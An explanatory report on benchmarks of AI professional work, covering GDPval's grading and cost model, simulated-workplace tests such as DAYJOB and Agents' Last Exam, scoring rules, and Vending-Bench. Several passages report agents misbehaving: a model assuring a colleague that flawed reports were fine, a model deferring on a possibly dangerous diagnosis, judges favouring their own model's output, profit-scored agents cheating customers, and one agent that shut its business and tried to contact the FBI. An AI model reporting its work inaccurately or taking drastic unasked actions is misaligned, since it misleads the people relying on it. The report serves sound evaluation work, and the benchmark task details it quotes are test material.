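Human graders agreed 71% of the time on this measure. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the graders were only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A verdict on a single task is therefore unreliable, but the average over many tasks is much steadier. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points if the nine comparisons on each task are independent, and nearly 7 if they always agree. The true margin is between these two, which is small enough to separate most of the models in the first round.

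OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other, but the grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models often favour their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python code and handled sounds other than speech poorly. They recommended grading by human experts as the better method.

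### Results in September 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had 38.8% on the same measure, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. OpenAI said the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work.

Ties count in the model's favour, so if there are any ties, a model equal to the human would score above 50%. For example, two equally good workers who tied in 10% of comparisons would each win or tie 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons and lost 52.4%, so it was further from equality than its 2.4-point distance from 50% suggests. The first version of the paper described Claude's result as "just over half the tasks", which Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected to just under half.

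The ranking also partly reflects the software used to run the models. The researchers ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, to use features such as Claude's file creation. They ran OpenAI's models through its API, with web search, a tool for running code and extra software libraries.

Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline in the Remote Labor Index. That finding came ten months later, from stronger agents doing different kinds of work, so both may be right. Results also varied by sector, and the strongest models performed nearly as well as the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade.

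Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to categorize the graders' written explanations, which give some idea of why models lost. Factual errors appeared in 2.2% of GPT-5's samples, missing content in 5.4% and broken formatting in 5.1%. Claude's figures were 2.7%, 3.8% and 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested deliverable altogether in 7.8% of its samples.

The GDPval paper concludes that factual errors were relatively rare. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the figures, because graders were explaining their preferences, not checking every fact. A grader who rejects a report for its unreadable tables has little reason to verify the numbers in them.

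### Formatting and context

Scores differed sharply by file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 46% for PDFs, 45% for Excel and 48% for PowerPoint, but only 14% for plain text, compared with GPT-5's 22%. These figures probably include ties, since most are close to Claude's overall 47.6%.

Language models do worst at plain text, which seems odd. One possible explanation is that graders are impressed by a polished layout, which plain text doesn't allow. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work, so format may not be the cause. A proper test would have graders compare the same content in several formats.

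An experiment with GPT-5 gives better evidence that presentation matters, because the tasks stayed the same. Many of GPT-5's losses involved obvious visual faults, so the researchers wrote a long prompt telling it to turn every page or slide into an image, look at the result and fix any problems. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

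The prompt, which was mainly about layout, raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. Having the model reason at much greater length raised it by up to 6.1 points, and the same change raised the older model o3's win rate by up to 4.3. The gain from the prompt was not all cosmetic, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check its deliverables against the request, and a client would care about some of the visual faults. Still, a model can gain a few points on GDPval without getting better at law or accounting.

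In another experiment, the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the missing context. This test used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates are not comparable with the main results.

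The experiment supports a common objection to GDPval, which is that part of the job is already done when the model receives the request. The research firm SemiAnalysis, for example, argues that gathering context is a large part of real work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The graders saw less of a problem, and considered 89% of the requests as clear and detailed as they would expect at work and only about 3% too detailed. Both views can be correct, because a realistic request may still follow hours of conversation that the test leaves out.

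### How bad the failures were

A model can lose one of these comparisons over anything from a missing detail to a dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts in the same occupation to rate how serious the failure was on tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated about 48% of GPT-5's responses as acceptable but weaker than the human's work, roughly 26% as bad and unfit for use, and about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. In the other 23% or so of cases, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version this time.

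The 3% applies only to comparisons GPT-5 lost. If it lost 61% of them, about 1.8% of all its deliverables, or one in 55, were catastrophic failures of this kind. Experts did not rate the human deliverables in the same way, so there is no human rate to compare. Professionals also make dangerous mistakes, and GPT-5's rate could be much worse than theirs or close to it.

### What checking does to the savings

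When it launched GDPval, OpenAI said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. It added that these figures covered only the model's running time and fees, not human oversight or the work of fitting the result into a workplace. The paper's cost model accounts for some of this omitted work.

For the gold subset, Patwardhan and colleagues report that humans took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review a model's deliverable. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the human, taking about 4.5 minutes. Its win rate in the cost model is 39%. The researchers define this as the share of deliverables rated better than the human's, but it almost certainly includes ties, because OpenAI later reported 38.8% for GPT-5's wins and ties combined. Including ties makes sense here because a professional could use work that is as good as their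 own.

The 90-fold figure assumes that nobody checks the result. In the more realistic case, a professional has the model try once, reviews the deliverable, and does the whole task by hand if it falls short:

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

H is the human's working time, M the model's time, R the review time and w the win rate. For GPT-5 this gives:

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 404 / 359.9 = 1.12

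Including review and repair reduces the 90-fold speed-up to 12%. The cost advantage shrinks too. The human's work costs $361 on average, the review $86 and GPT-5's attempt about $0.76, so the model is 474 times cheaper before anyone checks its work. With one attempt, review and repair, the cost advantage falls to a factor of 361 / (0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361), or 1.18.

| Model | Win rate in the cost model | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with review and repair | Cost ratio without review | Cost ratio with review and repair |
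|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 474 | 1.18 |

The two methods rank the models in opposite orders. GPT-4o has by far the highest ratios without review, but a professional who used it would work more slowly than one who did not. Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 28% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's w was well below that level, and o4-mini's was barely above it.

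Review time also limits how much time and money better models can save. If GPT-5 had won or tied every comparison, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable, so the speed-up would be 404 / 113.5, or about 3.6, and the cost ratio would be about 4.2. Halving the review time would raise the maximum speed-up to 6.8, so at high win rates faster checking helps more than further improving quality.

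The review time is uncertain. It comes from graders who were seeing a task for the first time, and a professional who had written the request would need less time to understand it. But someone who had to sign the document might check it more carefully than a grader who only had to pick the better one.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider having the model try again after each rejection, without limit. The speed-up for GPT-5 is then 404 / (113.5 / 0.39), or 1.39. That calculation applies the average success rate to every task. If GPT-5 instead succeeded 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others, its average would still be 39%, but no number of attempts would finish the second half. The researchers argue that in another respect their calculation understates the speed-up, because a professional would adjust the request after each failure and get quicker at checking.

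The assumption about repairs is also pessimistic. It has the professional start from scratch whenever the model's version loses, although experts rated about 71% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as acceptable or even better than the human's. If only the bad and catastrophic ones were redone, the speed-up from a single attempt would be about 2.2, but some of the accepted work would be weaker than the professional's own.

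Undetected mistakes, by contrast, reduce the savings. Trying GPT-5 once and reviewing its output saves about $54 per task. If reviewers missed one in ten of its catastrophic failures, an average cost of about $30,000 per missed failure would erase these savings. A badly formatted sales report would cost much less than that, but a wrong diagnosis could cost much more. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such costs.

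The paper also gives two different averages for the human's working time on the same 220 tasks: 404 minutes in the cost model and 569 minutes (9.49 hours) in a table of task characteristics. The average values differ too, at $361 and $398. Patwardhan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. With the longer time, GPT-5's speed-up after review would be 1.24 instead of 1.12, and the limit for a perfect model would be 5.0 instead of 3.6. With either time, the speed-up is far smaller than the 100-fold figure.

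### From 38.8% to 84.9%

Scores rose quickly after the launch. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2 Thinking and called it the company's first model to perform at or above the level of human experts. OpenAI says expert human judges did the grading, so the rise did not come from switching to an automated grader.

By mid-2026 several models had passed 80%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists the following scores, all with ties included:

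| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The claim that GPT-5.2 reached expert level holds up on this test even after allowing for ties. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless at least 41.8% were ties. For GPT-5.5, about 70% would have to be ties. Both models therefore very probably produced the preferred deliverable more often than the professional did. The test covers only complete requests and single deliverables, so it doesn't show how the models would do at the rest of the job.

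Small differences between the top scores may be due to chance. If OpenAI still used 220 tasks with nine comparisons each, the margin of error for a score of 85% would be between 1.6 and 4.7 points. GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be chance, unlike its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Disagreement among graders may also keep even an excellent model below 100%. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they reversed nearly a quarter of them, and some of GPT-5.5's losses are probably just as debatable.

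The higher scores also increase the speed-up estimated by the cost model. Assuming GPT-5's running time and the same review time, the speed-up is about 1.7 at a win rate of 70.9% and 2.3 at 84.9%. The win rate more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but the time needed for a task would fall only from 360 minutes to about 175, 109 of them spent on review.

From the beginning, OpenAI planned later versions with more occupations, more interaction and tasks that require the model to handle ambiguity. It has not published the tasks or grading method of the successor, GDPval v2, so outsiders cannot tell how far v2 carries out these plans, and a v2 score would not continue the series above. The original GDPval had also lost prominence by September 2026, when OpenAI left it out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’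 Has Arrived* noted.

### GDPval-AA and the missing human

GDPval-AA is a separate test by Artificial Analysis that keeps GDPval's 220 public tasks but changes nearly everything else. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model in version 2.1 can search the web, read pages, view images and run code, and has up to 250 steps to finish. All models use the same harness, which removes the difference between apps and programming interfaces that affected OpenAI's first comparison.

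The judges are three AI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. One of them, chosen at random, compares two anonymous submissions for the same task and picks the one that better meets the request. After an initial round of varied pairings, the company mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because those comparisons give more information than ones with a predictable result.

Using judges from three developers reduces the favouritism that Patwardhan and colleagues saw in OpenAI's automated grader, but does not remove it. If the three judges are used equally often, a GPT model still has a GPT judge in about a third of its comparisons, while a DeepSeek model never has a judge from its own family. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process those files directly.

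The ratings come from a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, the probability that a judge prefers submission A is:

P(judge prefers A) = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that A would win under a perfectly reliable judge, and q is the judge's reliability. If judges prefer A in 64% of comparisons, an ordinary Elo calculation puts A 100 points ahead. With a q of 0.9, p is 67.5% and the gap grows to about 127 points. The correction widens the gaps between models, so ratings from version 2.1 are not comparable with older ones, although Artificial Analysis says the order of the models stayed largely the same.

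Version 2.1 has no human baseline. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its highest setting, at 1,600. The previous version may have used human professional work instead. *GDPval-AA v2*, from systems-analysis.ru, says it did. That website is a weak source, but its account is consistent with Artificial Analysis's statement that version 2.1 changed only how the scale is fixed.

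The lack of a human reference point in GDPval-AA matters more than it would in most tests, because the original GDPval was meant to compare models with professionals. A model could rank first on GDPval-AA whether its work was far better or far worse than a professional's. Readers could roughly estimate where professionals would rank by using models that OpenAI's human graders also scored, but the two evaluations used different tools and judges. Artificial Analysis still publishes the ratings but dropped GDPval-AA from its composite index in version 5.0.

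## Simulated workplaces and the tests that followed GDPval

A GDPval request averages 337 words, comes with about one input file, and contains much of the context the model needs. Several tests from 2026 instead pair a short request with a simulated workplace full of files, many of them irrelevant, and the agent must find the context itself. Finley and colleagues measured the difference for DAYJOB, their test of healthcare and finance work. Healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, while finance requests average 81 words and about 26 files. The shortest request asks only for a brief document about a case for an upcoming hospital review meeting.

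Most of the newer tests also replace GDPval's expert graders with a program or an AI judge that marks the deliverable against a rubric. This is cheaper, but the result depends on what the rubric includes and how much of it the agent has to satisfy. TheAgentCompany had already combined a simulated workplace with a list of checkpoints in 2024, and the newer tests apply this approach to more professions and longer tasks.

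| Test | Tasks | Work covered | What the agent works with | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480 | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Simulated projects averaging 166 files | AI judge; about 4 criteria per task |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 (150 public) | 55 fields of digital work | Virtual computer with professional software | Mostly programs |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | Four business projects | Thousands of files per project | AI judges; rubrics and comparisons |
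| DAYJOB | 130 | Healthcare and finance | 8 to 122 files | AI agent as judge; about 50 criteria per task |
| GDPx | 206 | 11 technical and professional domains | Simulated work environments, up to 8 hours | Full pass by default in law and finance |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 100 | Documents, slides and spreadsheets | One or more input files | Programs |

### One task from request to grade

DAYJOB's fund-reporting task, whose rubric was used as an example earlier, starts with a colleague asking for a short memo on whether any problem should stop the reports from going out. The request doesn't mention prices. The instructions for all DAYJOB tasks tell the agent to work out its role from the files and not to ask for clarification.

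The workspace holds 13 files, including the firm's rules on which pricing source takes priority, a register of approved brokers, five files of prices and exchange rates, three reports from the accounting system and two emails. One email contains a table of ten share prices that someone at the firm typed by hand from the attached Bloomberg screens. The screen for a company called Nerovexa gives the price in "ZAr", meaning cents, but the table says "ZAR", meaning rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the reports as $26 million. The reports match the typed table, so an agent has to check the screen to find the error.

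GPT-5.6 Sol found two other holdings priced from the wrong source, which together understated the fund by $132,000, and it recommended delaying the reports. But it never questioned the Nerovexa price, and it told the colleague that nothing else needed fixing before the reports went out. A colleague who followed the memo would have fixed the two small errors and then sent the client reports that were still wrong by $25.7 million.

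After the agent finishes, the judge grades its work. The judge is also an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and it can open every file, run code and recalculate figures. It gives a verdict with evidence on each of the 20 criteria, and is instructed not to accept the first agent's description of what a file contains. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt at the task failed.

Finley and colleagues describe similar failures elsewhere. In one healthcare task, a clinician asks for a reading of the lab results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary facial paralysis. The chart mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, which could mean a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that the cause might be vascular, then reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and found the discharge reasonable. In a finance task, Qwen 3.8 Max counted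 electronic payments as printed checks, which gave 2,838 checks for 2025 instead of 138. It recommended outsourcing the printing, although the company could print 138 checks more cheaply itself. Both agents did orderly work from a wrong assumption, which someone reading only the finished document could easily miss.

### Building the workplaces

To build APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had professionals act out whole projects. Teams took roles such as partner and analyst, and one expert played the customer. Over five to ten days they exchanged messages, did research and produced the spreadsheets and slide decks a real customer would expect. The files they left behind became a "world" in which the agent works, with applications such as mail, chat and a calendar but no web search. Experts wrote 8 to 20 tasks for each of the 33 worlds.

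The tasks are much smaller than the projects. Experts estimated that a professional would need an average of 1.8 hours per task, and 422 of the 480 tasks require only a message in reply. In one, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places from the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings figure in the annual accounts. APEX-Agents therefore mostly tests whether an agent can find the right numbers and calculate correctly. It is a weaker test of producing a finished document, at which the leading models did about 5 to 7 points worse.

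The task writers could also try their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them based on the results. This probably made the final tasks especially hard for those three models. Each of them scored about 18%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the writers did not have, scored 24.0% and 23.0%. Better ability and the selection of tasks may each explain part of the gap.

AA-Briefcase uses larger workplaces. Artificial Analysis built four business projects that each run for several simulated weeks, with source files such as Slack exports, interview transcripts and board papers. Each week has two to five tasks. The agent does each task in a separate run, and later tasks can come with standard versions of the earlier work, so a mistake in the first week can't affect work in the third. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it leaves out one of the main dangers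 of a long project, which is that early mistakes carry over into later work.

For Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks, and engineers turned these into tasks on a virtual computer. When the paper appeared, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for final checks. Each task had to have a checkable result. Reproducing an existing game would qualify, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original, but designing a new role-playing game would not. This rule makes grading more reliable but excludes open-ended design work.

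*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* has simpler workspaces but gives every task a price and a measured working time. The average task took a person 2.32 hours and has an estimated price of $6.86, or about $3 an hour, while GDPval's cost model implies about $54 an hour. The gap exists partly because OmegaUse-OfficeVal uses jobs suited to a junior assistant, and partly because Chinese practitioners and experts gave its prices in yuan. The best model tested scored 17.91, compared with 27.79 for people on the same scale. Weighting the tasks by price changed which model came first. The whole benchmark is public, including the grading code, so outsiders can check the results in full, but developers can also train on the tasks.

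None of these designs fully reproduces how an employee gathers context. In DAYJOB and AA-Briefcase, the agent can learn only what is in the files and can't ask a colleague, whereas a person who suspected that a price was in cents could call someone to check.

### Full pass and partial credit

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one. Its average partial credit is 90%. If the criteria are independent, its chance of a full pass is:

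0.9^10 = 0.35

So the same work scores 90% under one rule and 35% under the other. The gap widens as rubrics get longer. With 48 criteria, about the median for DAYJOB's healthcare tasks, the chance of a full pass would be 0.6%.

Real criteria are seldom independent, so partial credit alone is a poor measure of how often an agent completes the work. An agent that misses exactly one of ten criteria on every task averages 90% but never passes, while an agent that meets every criterion on nine tasks and none on the tenth has the same average but passes 90% of the time.

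Failures on APEX-Agents tend to cluster in the same tasks. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average. If it had a 39.5% chance of meeting each of four criteria independently, it would pass about 2.4% of tasks, but it passed 24.0%. Some tasks are easier than others, and an agent that finds the right file and reads it correctly will often meet all the criteria.

The table shows how much the rule matters for the same attempts. The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be compared.

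| Test and model (2026) | Tasks | Full pass | Result under a more lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash, January | 480 | 24.0% | 39.5% of criteria met on average |
| DAYJOB healthcare, Claude Opus 5.5, September | 50 | 24.7% | 62.4% of attempts met at least 90% of criteria |
| DAYJOB finance, Claude Opus 5.5, September | 80 | 23.9% | 58.3% of attempts met at least 90% of criteria |
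| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 122 | 45.9% | 77.4% partial credit |

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports the results of AA-Briefcase at its launch in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable output. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

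Artificial Analysis uses a combined Elo rating as its headline instead of either figure. It turns the models' rubric results into simulated head-to-head matches, adds judges' comparisons of analysis and presentation, and fits the rating to both. For its composite index, it subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%, which is not a share of tasks or criteria.

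A model's consistency also affects what a full-pass rate means. Vidgen and colleagues ran every APEX-Agents task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, so someone who can recognise a good answer could get more out of these models than the 24.0% suggests. Someone who needs the same task done correctly every time would get less, since even Gemini 3 Flash, the most consistent model, passed only 13.4% of tasks on all eight attempts. In mid-2026 the score-tracking site LLM Stats listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33.5% on APEX-Agents.

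Whether a full pass is the fairer standard depends on the rubric. In APEX-Agents, experts included only criteria they considered essential, so an answer that misses one counts as incomplete. A DAYJOB rubric has about 50 criteria, and a deliverable could fail for missing a single less important one. When Finley and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 24.7% to 37.8% in healthcare and from 23.9% to 32.9% in finance. But because all criteria count equally, this looser standard could also pass a deliverable that misses a crucial one.

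Some tests handle this by giving more weight to certain failures. In Agents' Last Exam, instructions for a machine tool get zero if the tool would collide with something, and are otherwise scored for accuracy. In Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, an agent gets zero if it breaks a guardrail, such as a rule against changing certain records, and partial credit otherwise. Artificial Analysis's version of the legal test Harvey LAB requires a full pass and also gives zero for a material fabrication, such as a made-up citation. This approach is probably the most useful to employers, because they can quickly fix a missing heading but may never discover a false citation.

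Long rubrics also require a very accurate judge. Vidgen and colleagues compared their AI judge with human experts on 747 verdicts and found that it was right 98.5% of the time, but it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that an agent had met. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, a flawless answer would pass a rubric with four criteria about 93% of the time, but one with 48 criteria only 40% of the time. DAYJOB's judge is a different model that can examine the files more thoroughly, so its error rate may be much lower, but even a small rate would noticeably reduce the scores.

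The rubric judges in AA-Briefcase receive the deliverable but not the source files it cites, and they have instructions not to fail a citation merely because they cannot check it. A plausible but false citation could therefore pass unless the rubric contains the correct fact.

Finley and colleagues also give no pass rate for human professionals, so the score of 24.7% doesn't show how far Claude Opus 5.5 is from a competent nurse or accountant, who might also miss one criterion in 50.

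### From below 1% to 78.3% on Agents' Last Exam

In June 2026, agents fully passed fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 78.3% on the benchmark. The two figures differ in the model, the tasks and the scoring rule, so the gap between them does not measure improvement.

The June figure is an average over the main agents that Sun and colleagues tested on the hardest 38 tasks. Four of the 15 combinations of model and harness passed one task each, and the other 11 passed none. The highest partial-credit score was 12.8%. On all 152 public tasks, GPT-5.5 did best, fully passing 24.0%.

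The November figure is the sum of an earlier score and a reported gain. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the partial-credit measure. GPT-6 Astra has 73.1% on the leaderboard in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, published by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the test. That leaderboard covers a revised set of 122 tasks, while Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, covers 147 tasks from the first version.

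| Score | Model | Tasks | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Average of 15 agents | Hardest 38, version 1 | Full pass |
| 24.0% | GPT-5.5 | 152, version 1 | Full pass |
| 34.2% | GPT-6 Astra | 147, version 1 | Full pass |
| 59.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 147, version 1 | Partial credit |
| 42.6% | GPT-6 Astra | 122, version 1.1 | Full pass |
| 73.1% | GPT-6 Astra | 122, version 1.1 | Partial credit |
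| 78.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra | 122, version 1.1 | Partial credit |

GPT-6 Astra's four results separate the effect of partial credit from that of the revised task set. On the 122 tasks, the model scores 30.5 points higher with partial credit than on full passes. The move from 147 tasks to 122 raised the same model's full-pass rate by 8.4 points and its partial-credit score by 13.8. The best models improved between June and November, but the revised task set probably accounts for part of the increase in the top full-pass rate from 24.0% to 45.9%. Snorkel AI's current leaderboard has no separate score for the hardest tier.

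News reports don't always make the scoring rule clear. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives Astra's result as 59.3%, which matches its partial credit on the first version. Websites that collect scores can be more misleading. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* shows a rise of 32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November 2026. That is the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro's 43.2%, which is close to its full-pass rate on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, and a Google model's 75.8%, which is an average rubric score.

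The scoring rule can also change the ranking. On the 122 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly ahead of MiniMax M3.1 Flash in full passes, 30.3% to 29.5%, but over 10 points behind in partial credit. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, Astra led by 5.5 points, but its score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Astra would still lead on all 122, by between about 3.5 and 11 points, depending on how Fable would have done on those nine.

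The harness also affects the score. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 fully passed 13.2% of tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a rival coding tool. Across well-designed harnesses, Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of harness. They also found that about three-quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, often because the agent improvised a script instead of opening the software a specialist would use.

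### Should tests follow revenue or occupations?

GDPx, released at the beginning of November 2026, is SemiAnalysis's attempt at a successor to GDPval (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). SemiAnalysis chose the work in it on a different principle from GDPval's. It covers chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to develop better AI). SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

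Fourteen specialist companies, which also sell training data to AI developers, supplied the 206 tasks. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report, agents have up to eight hours per task and run in their developers' harnesses where possible. In the finance tasks, they must search thousands of files for the information they need.

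At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website with 12.0%, Gemini 4 Carbon was second with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra was third with 9.6%, although safety filters lowered some models' scores. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) updated the results on 26 November. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon still had 10.9%, which suggests that the higher top scores came from better models rather than a change in the test.

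These percentages may not be shares of tasks completed, because domains other than law and finance may award partial credit. Law and finance require a full pass by default, but those results barely distinguish the models, so SemiAnalysis also publishes a version with partial credit in both domains.

SemiAnalysis chose its domains because Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the strongest models bring a high return, rather than from the economy as a whole. They add in the November update that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. On this view, a test meant to track the strongest models should use the work that customers will buy them for. Choosing work by its share of GDP or from O*NET would fill the test with tasks for which nobody would use such a model.

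Costs give the argument some support. Tamindir reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per GDPx task, far too much for office work worth $6.86. On DAYJOB it cost $7.10 per healthcare attempt, or about $29 for each full pass. That looks cheap compared with paying a professional for the 13.6 hours the work would take, provided someone can tell the good deliverables from the bad ones. But prices change quickly. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, so work that doesn't justify the cost of a leading model today may justify it within a year.

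The forecast is also about AI companies' future revenue, which is only one meaning of economic value. A model that helped a public agency process benefit claims correctly might earn its developer little but be worth a great deal to claimants. Some of GDPx's own domains, such as alignment, fit the aim of testing important frontier work better than they fit a prediction about revenue.

Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam together, but the two tests choose work differently. GDPval starts from the largest sectors and wage bills. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues rejected a ranking by economic size. They used the official occupational classification to group occupations that involve similar computer work, and tried to cover every group.

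The best argument for this occupational approach is that nobody has to know in advance where AI will succeed. Sun and colleagues placed 16 earlier benchmarks on their map and found that 13 of the 55 fields appeared in none of them. They also argue that progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers. If so, a test limited to the sectors expected to bring in revenue would steer developers towards those sectors and help make the forecast come true. A broad test can also give workers, educators and governments warning of changes in occupations that AI companies don't see as a market, and it can show differences between fields that a test of a few lucrative ones would miss. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both had average partial credit of roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education.

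Broad coverage can leave few tasks per field, however. The current public version of Agents' Last Exam spreads 122 tasks over 55 fields, about two each. It has only two legal tasks, so one more success would raise a model's legal pass rate by 50 percentage points. GDPx has about 19 tasks per domain, enough for a rough comparison within each. A buyer choosing a model for chip design would learn more from GDPx. A labour ministry would learn more from Agents' Last Exam, but the benchmark would need many more tasks per field to support conclusions about any single occupation.

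## Agents that run a business and are scored by profit

The tests described so far end when the agent hands in its work. In a profit-scored test, the agent runs a business for weeks or months, often in simulated time, and is scored on the money it has left, not on its individual decisions. Mistakes carry over, so an agent that overpays for stock in March has less to spend in April. The final sum reflects many skills at once, but also luck, and an agent can raise it by cheating suppliers and customers.

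### Vending-Bench

In the original Vending-Bench, the agent uses its starting $500 to buy stock for the vending machine. It searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. GPT-4o writes their replies, using real information about each company. The agent orders by email, and the goods arrive a few days later. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices on the first agent's instructions. Each morning the first agent learns what sold and can order again or change its prices.

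The customers are a formula. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a base level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Before further adjustments, the calculation amounts to:

daily sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

Suppose a drink has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20% above the reference price, sales fall by 30% to 7. If each drink costs the agent $1, daily profit falls from $10 to $9.80. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise.

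Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But Claude's worst run ended at $476. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns did not cluster around the point where the model's memory filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

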